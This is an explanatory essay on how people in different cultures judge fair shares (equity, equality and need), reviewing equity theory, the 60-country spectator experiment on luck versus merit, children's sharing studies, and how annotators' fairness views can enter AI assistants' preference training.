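# How Cultures Differ on Fair Shares, and What AI Assistants Should Do About It

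## What do equity, equality and need mean, and how are preferences among them measured?

Distributive justice concerns how people should divide things such as wages, food, housework or the care of a parent. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about the right way to do this, while psychologists, economists and sociologists have mostly studied what ordinary people think is right. People's answers vary with where they live, whom they are dividing with and what they hope the division will achieve.

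An allocation norm is a shared rule about how people should divide a good or a burden. Most of the research is about three of them. Under equity, whoever contributes more gets more. Under equality, everyone gets the same, whatever they contributed or lack. Under need, resources go first to cover what each person requires. In policy debates, "equity" often means correcting for disadvantage, which is closer to what this literature calls need. To avoid confusion, some researchers call the contribution rule "merit" instead, as Gilgen and Zangger (2025) do in *From principles to practice*, a Swiss study of how people set salaries.

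These differences now matter for AI assistants too. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude how to split rent, an inheritance or a bonus, and companies train these assistants partly on which answers other people liked. If those people would have divided the money differently from the user, the advice may seem unfair to the user, and nobody involved will easily see why.

### Dividing 120 dollars

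Suppose Ana and Ben earned 120 dollars together, and Ana did two thirds of the work. Her essential costs (rent, food, medicine) come to 20 dollars, and Ben's come to 80.

| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana has left after essential costs | Ben has left after essential costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 80 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| Equality | 60 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Need | 30 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Equity pays 40 dollars for each third of the work. Equality splits the money evenly, whatever the work or the bills. The need rule sets aside 100 dollars for both people's bills and splits the remaining 20 evenly. Each rule treats Ana and Ben alike in a different way. Equity gives them the same pay per unit of work, equality gives them the same sum, and need leaves them the same amount after bills. Ana and Ben can therefore agree that they should be treated equally and still want different splits.

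Need is the least settled of these rules. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks whether the people with the greatest needs should have first claim on whatever is available, or whether shares should be in proportion to need. With 120 dollars, this makes little difference. Ben has four fifths of the costs, so proportional shares would give Ana 24 and Ben 96, instead of 30 and 90. If the two had earned only 60 dollars, first claim for the neediest would give Ben everything, while proportional shares would give Ana 12 and Ben 48. Someone who "prefers need" could mean any of these, and a survey that offers only one version will not show which.

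The rules can also produce the same split by coincidence. If Ben had done three quarters of the work, equity would give 30/90, just as need does. Gilgen and Zangger note that the principles sometimes lead to the same outcome and sometimes conflict. To find out which rule a person follows, researchers therefore have to build cases where the rules give different answers.

### From one rule to three

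Psychologists studied equity before equality or need. In 1961, the sociologist George Homans proposed that people expect rewards in proportion to what they put in. *Citizenship and Social Justice* (Bernts, d'Anjou and Houtman, 1992) recounts how psychologists turned this into equity theory, which became the main approach to the subject.

The original statement of the theory comes from Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, who worked at General Electric and had wages in mind. A worker brings inputs to a job, such as effort, training and seniority, and receives outcomes, such as pay and status. The worker then looks at somebody else, usually a co-worker, and compares. In the formula that equity theorists settled on, the exchange is fair when

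Ana's outcomes ÷ Ana's inputs = Ben's outcomes ÷ Ben's inputs.

If Ana does two thirds of the work and Ben does one third, an equity split of $120 gives Ana $80 and Ben $40, so each gets $40 per third of the work. An even split gives Ana $30 per third and Ben $60, so equity theory predicts that both will feel something is wrong.

Ben's discomfort at being overpaid is the more surprising part. Adams thought people would tolerate more overpayment than underpayment because they can attribute overpayment to good luck. He cited observations of British workers who complained or wanted to change jobs when paid 10 percent below the fair level, but felt favoured and a little uneasy when paid 10 to 15 percent above it. He acknowledged that there was no direct, reliable evidence on the two thresholds.

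Equity depends on what counts as an input, which Adams left to the perception of the people involved. He describes Paris-born bank clerks who resented earning the same as colleagues from the provinces for identical work. They thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay, but the bank's managers disagreed. Adams thought culture decides much of what people count as an input. He wrote that Americans widely believed reward should follow effort, whereas pay in Japanese factories of the 1950s depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and hardly at all on output.

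Family size is an awkward item on that list because it looks like need rather than a contribution. Equity theory can still explain its use if Japanese workers regarded a large family as an input. But if anything people regard as an input counts as one, almost any division is equitable to somebody, and the theory predicts little. The alternative is to reserve "equity" for division according to contribution and accept that people also use other rules.

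The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal took this second course. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, begins by observing that every social system, from a small group to a whole society, has to allocate rewards and resources. As Bernts and colleagues summarise his account, proportion to contribution is one justice rule among several, and people often use equality or need instead. He also widened the subject to include how decisions are made, as Tyler and Smith (1995) describe in *Social Justice and Social Movements*. People care about fair procedures separately from fair amounts, so Ana might accept a split she dislikes if she had a proper say in it.

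Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist at Columbia University, also proposed when each rule would apply. His interest in justice grew out of his work on cooperation. For his dissertation, he compared student groups whose members competed for grades on a curve with groups whose members all received the group's average grade. Deutsch (1999), in *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, recalled that he only later recognised these as two systems of distributive justice. When he reviewed the research on justice in the early 1970s, he was dissatisfied with equity theory. Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, attributes this to the theory's neglect of other principles and its Western, economic assumptions.

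In a 1975 article, "Equity, Equality, and Need", Deutsch proposed that the choice of rule depends on what the group is for. People who cooperate mainly to produce something will favour equity. They will favour equality if their common goal is to create or keep enjoyable social relations, and need if it is to foster the members' development and welfare. For the same money, work and bills, the hypothesis therefore predicts 80/40 if Ana and Ben are contractors who met last week, 60/60 if they are friends who ran a stall at a fair for fun, and 30/90 if they are sister and brother and Ben's costs are medical.

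Deutsch also proposed a more general "crude law of social relations", which says that the typical effects of a kind of relationship tend to bring about that kind of relationship. Coleman describes it as a feedback loop in which cooperation and competition each lead to more of the same. If the law also holds for shares, friends split things equally, and splitting things equally makes people friendlier. A couple who start paying each other strictly by contribution might then behave more like business partners.

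Salaries offer a check on the productive part of the hypothesis. Gilgen and Zangger had respondents in a representative Swiss survey divide 18,000 francs among three imaginary new hospital employees, all working full time. The researchers varied seven characteristics of the employees, including occupation (cleaner, nurse or doctor), commitment to the job, health and whether they had children. Occupation and commitment affected the salaries most, as Deutsch would expect. But respondents also considered need, especially dependent children, and they discriminated against women and against men from ethnic minorities. People seem to lean toward equity at work while still considering other things. The occupation result is a little ambiguous, because respondents may have paid the doctor more for contributing more or for having higher status.

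Deutsch's hypothesis is weak where it relies on a group's "goal", because most real groups have several. The members of a family business, for example, want to make money and also to stay on good terms. Worse, if a researcher infers the goal from the rule that people chose, the hypothesis cannot fail. A proper test has to fix the goal or the relationship before observing how people divide the money.

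### Four ways of asking

A vignette is a short description of an invented case. In one from *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, respondents divide 12 grapefruit as justly as they can between Jones and Smith, who differ in at most one respect. For instance, Smith may need more grapefruit than Jones, or may believe that grapefruit are less nutritious than Jones thinks. Since nothing else differs, the researcher can tell what changed the answer. Respondents can also rate a division someone else has made. Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, summarizes a series of vignette studies on need and reports that impartial observers judge fairness by degrees. Vignettes are cheap to run and can describe situations that no laboratory could stage, such as those involving families or famines. But because no one receives the grapefruit, respondents can be generous without giving anything up, or choose whatever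 answer they think reflects well on them.

In a reward-allocation task, the participant divides a fixed sum among people who differ in performance or in some other way. The recipients may be real or imaginary. In *Equity Judgment* (Mellers, 1981), for example, participants distributed money among hypothetical faculty members. The Swiss hospital study combines this kind of task with a vignette. The fixed sum is useful because the participant can't give Ana an extra dollar without giving Ben a dollar less.

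People can choose the same amounts for different reasons. Someone who gives equity a weight of 60 percent and need a weight of 40 percent would award Ana 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 dollars, exactly what someone who favors equality would award her. To tell the two people apart, a researcher has to change the work or the costs and ask again. Assumptions about effort can also make the reason unclear. *The Effect of Organismic Disadvantage on Allocation Behavior in Children* (1979) uses equity theory to predict that people will give a disadvantaged worker more than the worker's performance warrants, because they assume that the worker tried harder. Someone who gives Ben an extra ten dollars could therefore be acting out of sympathy or applying equity with effort as the input.

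Dictator games put the decider's own money at stake. The experimenter gives one player a sum, and that player alone decides how much to pass to a second player. This shows how much people will give up, but it is a poor guide to what they think is fair, because self-interest also affects the choice. If Ana is the dictator and keeps 80 dollars, she may believe in equity, or she may just want the money. If she keeps only 30, her choice is much more informative. In the simplest version of the game, neither player has earned the money, so there are no contributions on which to base an equitable split. Experimenters who want to study contribution therefore have to add a stage in which the players work for the money.

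In the impartial-spectator design, two people do a task, and a third person, who gains nothing from the choice, decides how to divide their reward. The workers are real people and receive real money. The experimenter can also vary whether one worker came out ahead through better work or through luck, a comparison that researchers have since run in 60 countries. However, the design covers only a small part of life. The workers are usually anonymous strangers to the spectator, so the results are weak evidence of how the same spectator would divide money with a brother. Spectators who favour need also give up none of their own money to do so.

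A sentence like "people in this country prefer equality" is hard to interpret because it might describe a stated norm (the rule people name as the proper one), a private preference (what they would choose if it were up to them), or behaviour. Gilgen and Zangger give the example of a firm that pays entirely by merit. Everyone there accepts merit as the most legitimate rule for the setting, but one employee would rather see pay follow need. If asked what is fair at work, this employee will probably say "merit". Gilgen and Zangger also cite a vignette study in which only about a third of the variation in people's beliefs about justice reflected principles they shared, which leaves a lot of room for people to disagree privately while accepting a common norm.

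People's behaviour can differ from both the rule they endorse and the outcome they privately want. Ana may say that whoever does the work should get the money, privately wish that Ben's rent were covered, and then propose 60/60 to avoid an awkward conversation. Asking people how satisfied they are would not resolve this, because satisfaction is different from judging something fair. In the research that Tyler and Smith review, judgments of fairness depended more on comparison with other people, while satisfaction depended more on the absolute size of the reward and on what people had expected.

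### Where fair shares enter an assistant's training

A language model first learns to continue text from a large collection of writing. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly collect preference data by having people, called annotators, read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that annotators chose. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Some developers also have an AI model make some of the comparisons, using principles that people wrote.

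Views about fair shares enter when the annotator compares the answers. Suppose a user asks how Ana and Ben should divide their $120, and one answer recommends 80/40 while the other recommends 60/60. An annotator who imagines business partners may pick 80/40, and one who imagines friends may pick 60/60. The record includes the request, the answers and the choice. It usually doesn't show what the annotator imagined, or whether the choice expressed a norm or a private preference. The annotator also gives up no money by choosing, so the choice is closer to a vignette response than to a dictator game decision as evidence about fairness.

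## When do people in different countries accept unequal shares?

An annotator who compares two answers about Ana and Ben's money is in nearly the same position as an impartial spectator, except that the annotator's choice doesn't affect what anyone is paid. In "Fairness Across the World", published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden put more than 65,000 people from 60 countries in the spectator's position with real money. These countries hold about 80 percent of the world's population.

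### The United States and Norway

The design comes from an earlier comparison of the United States and Norway. Americans live with far more income inequality than Norwegians do, and their government redistributes less. Americans may find inequality fairer, or they may share the Norwegian idea of fairness but believe that rich people earned their money or that redistribution wastes a lot of it. To separate these explanations, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, gave 1,000 people in each country the same cases to decide and told them all where the inequality came from and what it would cost to remove.

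The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paired the workers and provisionally gave six dollars to one and nothing to the other. Each spectator decided the final pay of one pair. Before deciding, some spectators learned that the winner was chosen by luck, and others that the winner had been more productive. A third group learned that the winner was chosen by luck and that some of any money moved to the loser would be lost.

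The researchers measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. On average, it was 0.43 after the Americans' decisions and 0.24 after the Norwegians', a gap about as large as the one in actual income inequality between the two countries. Both groups had judged the same cases with the same facts, so differing beliefs about the rich could not explain the gap.

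Americans were not more likely than Norwegians to be meritocrats, though, which in this literature means people who think that inequality from performance is fair and inequality from luck is not. The researchers estimated that 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians held this view. More Americans than Norwegians were libertarians, who think both kinds of inequality are fair, and more Norwegians than Americans were egalitarians, who think neither is.

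### Six dollars and nothing in 60 countries

The polling company Gallup ran the worldwide version of the experiment in its 2018 World Poll, which interviews representative samples. In a draft presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported at least 1,000 respondents in each country, with larger samples in China (over 3,600), India (3,000) and Russia (2,000). The workers came from the same online pool whatever the spectator's country, and the researchers adjusted the sums to local purchasing power. They randomly assigned each spectator to one of three treatments: luck, merit, or luck with a cost. In their preregistered plan, also titled *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues (2019) aimed for about 20,000 spectators per treatment.

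Spectators had three options. In the costly treatment, half of whatever they took from the winner disappeared on the way to the loser.

| Spectator's choice | Winner / loser, no cost | Winner / loser, half lost | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | $6 / $0 | $6 / $0 | 1 |
| Redistribute some | $4.50 / $1.50 | $3.60 / $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalize | $3 / $3 | $2 / $2 | 0 |

When two people receive x and y, the Gini used here is |x − y| ÷ (x + y). For the middle option, it is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 without the cost and 2.40 ÷ 4.80 = 0.5 with it. The cost doesn't change the Gini by itself, so any rise in the average Gini in the costly treatment comes from spectators choosing differently.

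In this experiment, accepting inequality from merit means accepting that better performance justifies a larger share, without specifying how much larger. Equity is stricter, giving Ana two thirds of the money for two thirds of the work. The merit treatment initially gave the more productive worker all the money, however close the two workers' output was. A spectator who believed in strictly proportional shares, and who guessed that the more productive worker had done two thirds of the work, would have wanted a $4 / $2 split, but the nearest option was $4.50 / $1.50.

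The researchers also did not vary need. They told spectators nothing about either worker's rent, health or children, so anyone who would have put need first could not do so. The results therefore cannot show how many people in any country would choose the 30/90 split for Ana and Ben.

### Luck, merit and cost

*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that spectators left an average Gini of 0.366 when luck had picked the winner and 0.678 when performance had. That is 85 percent more inequality. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) points out that this does not mean 85 percent of people supported unequal pay.

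The cost made much less difference. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports an average Gini of 0.417 in the costly treatment, 14 percent higher than in the luck treatment. Most spectators were either willing to destroy two of the six dollars to undo a lucky win or unwilling to undo it even for free.

The published averages put the effect of merit at 0.312 Gini points, compared with 0.259 in the 2020 draft. Weighting may explain the difference. China and India had the largest samples and the smallest merit effects, so they pull the estimate down if every respondent counts equally. The draft put the effect of the cost at 0.050. In both versions, the effect of merit was at least five times that of the cost.

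To interpret the small effect of the cost, Almås and colleagues used a simple model. Let y be the loser's final pay, m the amount the spectator thinks the loser should fairly get, c the cost of redistribution, and β the weight on fairness relative to efficiency. The spectator picks the y that makes this as large as possible:

V(y) = −β(y − m)² − (cy)²

With no cost, the best choice is y = m, so the spectator does what seems fair. When half the money disappears, each dollar that reaches the loser destroys another dollar, so c = 1 and the best choice is y = mβ ÷ (β + 1). Take a spectator who thinks that $2 / $2 is fair. If β is 1, the ideal payment to the loser drops to $1, and the closest option is $1.20. If β is 9, the ideal drops only to $1.80, and the closest option is still $2. Anyone who shares this view of what is fair and has a β above 4 will equalize, just as they would if redistribution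 were free. We would therefore expect the cost to have a weak effect if most people care much more about fairness than about waste, but with only three options, the experiment could also miss a mild dislike of waste.

### Norway, the United States, India and China

Spectators almost everywhere tolerated more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck. They disagreed most about inequality that came from luck. The table shows where four countries rank among the 60, based on the country results in the 2020 draft. Rank 1 means the country tolerated the least inequality or, where the table compares luck with merit, had the smallest increase from luck to merit.

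| Country | Inequality left after luck | Inequality left after merit | Increase from luck to merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Norwegians equalized gains from luck more than people in any other country. They accepted much more inequality when the winner had performed better, but Norway was still among the more equal countries. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden said that Norway "isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country", which surprises people who know it for its taxes and welfare state. Americans left about a typical amount of inequality when the winner was lucky, but only three countries left more when the winner had performed better.

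Indian and Chinese spectators reacted least to whether inequality came from luck or merit. The University of Zurich press release *Luck or merit?*, published on AlphaGalileo, reports that majorities in both countries opposed redistributing gains from luck. But India ranked in the middle for acceptance of inequality based on merit, while China ranked near the top for acceptance of both kinds.

The inequality people accept may rise only slightly between luck and merit for opposite reasons. Bangladesh had the third smallest increase, after India and China. Spectators there left less inequality than those in any other country when merit decided the earnings, and ranked 40th when luck did. Many of them seem to have wanted equal pay even when one worker had done better. In China, the increase was small because so many spectators left the winner with everything even when luck decided. To tell such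 countries apart, the researchers had to estimate how many people held each fairness view.

### From choices to fairness views

Suppose that in some country, 20 percent of the spectators in the luck treatment accept inequality, and 70 percent of those in the merit treatment do. Only libertarians accept inequality from luck, so they make up 20 percent of the population. Libertarians and meritocrats both accept inequality from merit, so meritocrats make up 70 minus 20, or 50 percent. The remaining 30 percent are egalitarians, who want equal pay even when performance differs.

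In general, if a share L accepts inequality from luck and a share M accepts it from merit:

- libertarians = L
- meritocrats = M − L
- egalitarians = 1 − M

This works because the researchers assigned spectators to treatments at random. The luck and merit groups should therefore hold about the same mix of views, so the researchers can combine their answers as if one group had answered both questions.

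Researchers can use this subtraction to find the share of a population that holds each view, but not to label any individual, since each person chose only once. Someone who equalized a lucky gain might be a meritocrat or an egalitarian, and someone who let the better worker keep the six dollars might be a meritocrat or a libertarian.

The method also assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit. Suppose 5 percent of people did, perhaps because they saw a lucky draw as fate and a contest between workers as degrading. The same 20 percent acceptance for luck and 70 percent for merit could then come from 15 percent libertarians, 55 percent meritocrats, 25 percent egalitarians and these 5 percent. The method would still report 20, 50 and 30 percent for the three groups, undercounting meritocrats by 5 points and overcounting each of the other two by 5. In the most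 extreme case, where everyone who accepts inequality from luck rejects it from merit, the true share of meritocrats would be 70 percent.

That extreme is far-fetched, but the assumption may be safer in some countries than in others. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and think everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who thinks this way may not see a random draw as arbitrary, so the treatment may not describe the undeserved gain the researchers intended.

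With this method, the published paper classifies 37 percent of people worldwide as meritocrats, 37 percent as libertarians and 27 percent as egalitarians (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), as Rutar reports. Canada had the most meritocrats, at 70 percent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65. China had the most libertarians, at 71 percent, followed by Vietnam at 64 and Uganda at 63. The share of egalitarians varied less between countries. Meritocrats were more common in richer and more individualistic countries, though this correlation does not show the cause.

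### Are most Chinese people libertarians?

The study's figure of 71 percent fits badly with other research on China. *Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports a survey comparing China with the United States and Germany. Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and in this respect they were closer to Americans than Germans were. But they also supported government redistribution about as much as Germans and much more than Americans, whereas a political libertarian would not support it.

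Science Norway's *Chinese are more right wing than Americans* reports a survey in which 20 percent of Chinese adults described themselves as libertarians and opposed government redistribution. This is consistent with the 71 percent in "Fairness Across the World", which measures something different. There, a "libertarian" is someone who would let a lucky stranger keep the money, and such a person could still favor high taxes on the rich.

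People who left an unequal split alone may have been avoiding interference rather than accepting the inequality. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) proposed that Chinese respondents may be more reluctant to make an active choice when real money is at stake. They ran a redistribution experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how unequal the starting split was. The Chinese students left the split as it was more often than the French students did, both when it was very unequal and when it was relatively equal.

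So Chinese students didn't simply prefer large gaps. Their behavior could reflect a reluctance to overrule an existing arrangement or a libertarian belief that people own whatever they were first given. Either would lead someone to leave both splits alone. A case in which the better worker starts with less would help distinguish meritocrats from people who won't intervene, since a meritocrat should want to move money toward the better worker.

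The experiment therefore gives good evidence of what Chinese spectators do about a stranger's lucky gain, but weaker evidence of why they do it. If reluctance to intervene explains part of the result, then fewer than 71 percent of people in China think inequality from luck is fair, and some of the 71 percent are meritocrats or egalitarians who chose not to intervene.

### Unequal rewards for children

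Cappelen and Tungodden returned to China and Norway with Ranveig Falch and Zhongjing Huang to study inequality between children. In their experiment, described by Urban (2025) in *Fair or Unfair?*, over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway made decisions about pairs of children who had completed the same task. Only one child in each pair had received a reward, and the adult could keep the rewards unequal or equalize them. Norwegians were far more likely to equalize.

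Some of the children were only five years old. Tungodden told Science Norway that adults in Norway accepted almost no inequality between children. In China, adults accepted inequality from luck almost as readily between five-year-olds as between adults. Adults made the decisions, so these results show how adults think children should be treated and don't measure children's own views.

Adults can make such choices for reasons that have little to do with who deserves the reward. Urban links the choices to beliefs about childhood as well as beliefs about merit and luck. An adult who thinks children should get used to disappointment might leave a five-year-old with nothing and still find the result unfair. The method above would count that adult as accepting inequality from luck.

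### Disagreement within countries

Meritocrats are most common in Canada, where they make up 70 percent of people. Even there, the chance that two randomly chosen people are both meritocrats is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so in about half of pairs at least one person holds another view.

Personal characteristics do little to predict who disagrees within a country. In the 2020 draft by Almås and colleagues, women left 0.013 Gini points less inequality than men from the same country, and city dwellers left 0.011 less than people elsewhere in it. Both gaps are tiny compared with the 0.259-point effect of changing the cause of inequality from luck to merit. Higher education made no statistically significant difference.

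Politics matters somewhat more. In the earlier experiment in the United States and Norway, Almås and colleagues found that conservatives in both countries accepted more inequality than other people did, but the political gap within each country was smaller than the gap between the countries.

Some groups differ greatly from their compatriots. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell, an Ivy League university in New York State. The winner again started with six dollars and the loser with nothing, and the students could move money between the two in 50-cent steps.

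| Group | Gini after luck | Gini after merit | Increase from a 50 percent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell MBA students, first decisions | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Representative US samples | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The figures for luck and merit in the bottom row combine four studies, while the figure for cost comes from the earlier experiment in the United States and Norway. On luck, the gap between the students and the average American was about two thirds as large as the gap between Americans and Norwegians. That comparison is somewhat uncertain, because the students' Gini for luck was statistically indistinguishable from that of two of the four US samples. The difference on cost is clearer, because the students responded more strongly than participants in any country in the worldwide study. Cornell business undergraduates responded almost as strongly as the MBA students. Preuss and colleagues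 could not tell whether business school teaches people to dislike waste or attracts people who already do.

Each student made three decisions, one for each treatment, so the researchers could see how the same person treated luck and merit. Based on first decisions alone, they classified 10 percent of students as egalitarians, 23 percent as libertarians and 23 percent as meritocrats. The other 44 percent fit none of these three fairness views, compared with about 19 percent in the representative US samples. The shares were roughly similar when the researchers used all the decisions, which is some reassurance about studies that can ask each person only once.

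The most common pattern among the remaining students was a weak form of meritocracy. These students took more from lucky winners than from better performers, but let the lucky winners stay ahead. For example, a student might take two dollars from a lucky winner, leaving a $4 / $2 split, and one dollar from a better performer, leaving a $5 / $1 split. Preuss and colleagues call these students "moderates", and they made up about a fifth of the class.

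Moderates accept some inequality in both treatments, but they care about why the winner won. The simple subtraction still counts them as libertarians, because L is the share of people who accept any inequality from luck. Preuss and colleagues reserved "libertarian" for people who take nothing from a lucky winner, so their categories did not cover everyone. The worldwide shares add up to 100%, with no separate category for moderates.

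### What people think causes inequality

Spectators in the experiment knew why one worker had more, but in real life people have to guess, and their guesses affect what they want done about inequality. Gallup therefore also asked respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with different explanations of why the rich in their country were richer than the poor: hard work, luck, innate ability, family opportunities, willingness to take risks, patience, selfishness and illegal activities. Respondents also rated the claim that the rich would work and invest less if the government raised their taxes.

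The working-paper version of *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reported that people worldwide thought luck played a greater role than merit in creating inequality. People disagreed more about the cost of redistribution. According to the 2020 draft, people in rich countries were more likely to blame inequality on circumstances such as luck and family background, and less likely to think redistribution is costly. So people in the countries with the most meritocrats are not especially convinced that their own rich people deserve their wealth.

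Two people can agree about what would be fair and still vote for opposite policies because they disagree about how the rich got their money. A meritocrat will accept the wealth of the rich if she thinks they worked harder, but will want to tax it if she thinks they had better-connected parents. Cappelen and Tungodden made this argument in a September 2026 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarizes.

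The survey answers fit this account. In the 2020 draft, people who attributed inequality to luck, family background, crime or selfishness wanted more redistribution, as did people who had left less inequality between the two workers. People who attributed inequality to hard work wanted less. These are correlations, and some people may choose beliefs that suit the policy they already prefer. The researchers found no correlation between what people did in the experiment and what they believed about the rich, so knowing that someone would let the better worker keep the six dollars doesn't help much in predicting whether they think the rich in their own country have earned their money.

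## Do children and small-scale societies reward merit in the same way?

Adults in almost all of the 60 countries treated merit differently from luck. People everywhere may be inclined to reward merit, or they could learn to do so from schools, wages and markets, which most of the world has. Researchers try to separate these explanations by studying children, who have had less time to learn, and small-scale societies, where people produce much of their own food and mostly deal with others they know.

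### A rigged fishing game

In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) studied 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three communities. Fifty-six lived in a German suburb. Another 54 were Samburu, from a herding community in Kenya where elders hold most of the wealth and make most decisions. The other 45 were Haiǁom, from a community of about 200 people in Namibia that lives partly by gathering wild food and values equal sharing.

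Each child played with a familiar partner of the same sex and about the same age. They used magnetic rods to fish cubes out of two tanks. The researchers fixed the catch in advance by secretly making some cubes less magnetic, so that they fell off the rod. In one condition, one child caught nine cubes and the other caught three. In another, both caught six. In a third, the children didn't fish, and the experimenter gave nine cubes to one child and three to the other. The children took part in the three conditions on different days, with a new partner each time.

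The experimenter then put 12 treats, one per cube, in a narrow tube, told the children to move them into their own cups, and left the room. The treats came out of the tube one at a time, which gave the children time to negotiate. Here is how the pairs divided the treats after one child had caught nine cubes and the other three:

| | German | Haiǁom | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 27 | 22 | 26 |
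| Child with nine cubes got more | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| Equal split | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Child with nine cubes got less | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Median treats for child with nine cubes | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |

German pairs most often gave nine treats to the child with nine cubes, as equity requires. In most Haiǁom pairs, that child also got the larger share, but typically only seven treats. Samburu pairs split the treats very unequally, but the child who had caught more cubes was about as likely to get fewer treats as more. If Ana had done three quarters of the work for the 120 dollars, the typical German split would give her 90 and the typical Haiǁom split 70.

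When the experimenter had handed out the cubes, the most common division in all three groups was 6/6. The German and Haiǁom children were therefore responding to who had caught the cubes, not just copying the numbers in front of them.

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that German children divide rewards precisely in proportion to productivity. That is true of the typical pair, but only 14 of the 27 pairs split the treats 9/3, and nine split them equally. Equal splits were more common among German pairs than among Haiǁom pairs, so a researcher who counted only exact 6/6 splits would have ranked the German children as more egalitarian. The Haiǁom children were more egalitarian in that the gaps between their shares were smaller.

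The Samburu result is the hardest to interpret. Even when both children had caught six cubes, only 6 of 27 Samburu pairs split the treats equally, compared with 24 of 26 German pairs and 14 of 21 Haiǁom pairs. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children have little practice at dividing things because elders usually do it. If so, the children may have no particular rule for this situation, rather than a rule that ignores merit. The children also kept whatever ended up in their cups, so some of the unequal splits may just reflect which child grabbed faster.

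The rigging creates another problem, because the two children fished for the same length of time and may well have tried equally hard. One caught three times as many cubes only because of magnets that neither knew about. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested output without separating effort from skill, and that other cultures may care about different aspects of merit. Adams made a similar point about what counts as an input. If Haiǁom children think effort matters more than the catch, a 7/5 split is close to what they should choose.

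### Cookies and candies

Chevallier, Xu and colleagues (2015) made the difference in effort obvious in *Preschoolers’ Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies*. They told 39 children in Osaka and 42 in Shanghai, aged four and five, a story about two friends baking cookies. One friend gets bored and leaves to play with her doll, while the other finishes the tiring work alone. Each child then received three cookies to give to the two friends.

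At first, the children could give out as many cookies as they liked. In Japan, 29 of the 39 gave one to each friend and stopped, and only six gave two to the harder worker and one to the other. Among the Chinese children, 18 chose equality and 19 favored the harder worker. The experimenter then asked anyone with cookies left over to give them out too, which made an equal split impossible. By the end, 72 percent of the Japanese children and 83 percent of the Chinese children had favored the harder worker. In an earlier study with the same procedure, Western preschoolers had done so 74 percent of the time.

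Most of the Japanese children preferred equality but favored the harder worker when an equal split wasn't possible. This is weaker than believing the harder worker should get more. As Chevallier and colleagues point out, a child may see two cookies for the harder worker as the better of two unfair outcomes, or may simply like hard workers. Still, 48 of the 81 children explained their choice by mentioning who had done more work.

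The Chinese children's choices contrast with those of Chinese adults in the 60-country experiment, who distinguished very little between luck and merit. Chevallier and colleagues suggest that Chinese schools teach children early that better performance deserves a better reward. The tasks also differed. The children were filling two empty plates, so reluctance to change an existing split could not affect their choices. But 42 children from one private preschool in Shanghai are too few to support strong conclusions about China.

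*Flexible Fairness* (Huppert, 2022) is a much larger study of 2,163 children aged 4 to 11 from cities in 13 countries, including Jordan, Cuba, Turkey, Taiwan, Norway and the United States. Each child divided four candies between two imaginary children and could keep none. In the merit version, one imaginary child had done all her work that day, and the other had played with her toys instead of doing her work. The researchers subtracted the lazy child's candies from the hardworking child's, so a 2/2 split scored 0, a 3/1 split scored 2, and giving everything to the hardworking child scored 4.

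(In two other versions, the imaginary children differed in how many candies they already had, or in whether one had a broken leg. Huppert uses "equity" for all three kinds of unequal division, including those based on need.)

Children in all 13 countries moved away from equal splits as they got older. Four- and five-year-olds behaved similarly everywhere, but by the age of six, children in the most individualistic countries were dividing more unequally than those in the most collectivist ones. This second finding is shaky, because the evidence that the effect of age varied by culture was right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .05) when the researchers pooled the three versions. In the merit version alone, the result missed that threshold and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

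A difference in level did hold up in the merit version. Age mattered more than a country's individualism. Other things equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in age raised the score by 0.46 candies, while a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's individualism rating raised it by 0.18. All the children lived in cities, though, so the study can't show whether children in a herding or foraging community would change with age in the same way.

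### Is merit a Western idea?

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that some basic notions of distributive justice are cultural constructions, not universal human intuitions. Chevallier and colleagues argue that common principles underlie children's fairness despite cultural differences. I think the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because "merit" can mean either that doing more is a reason to get more or that shares should match contributions exactly.

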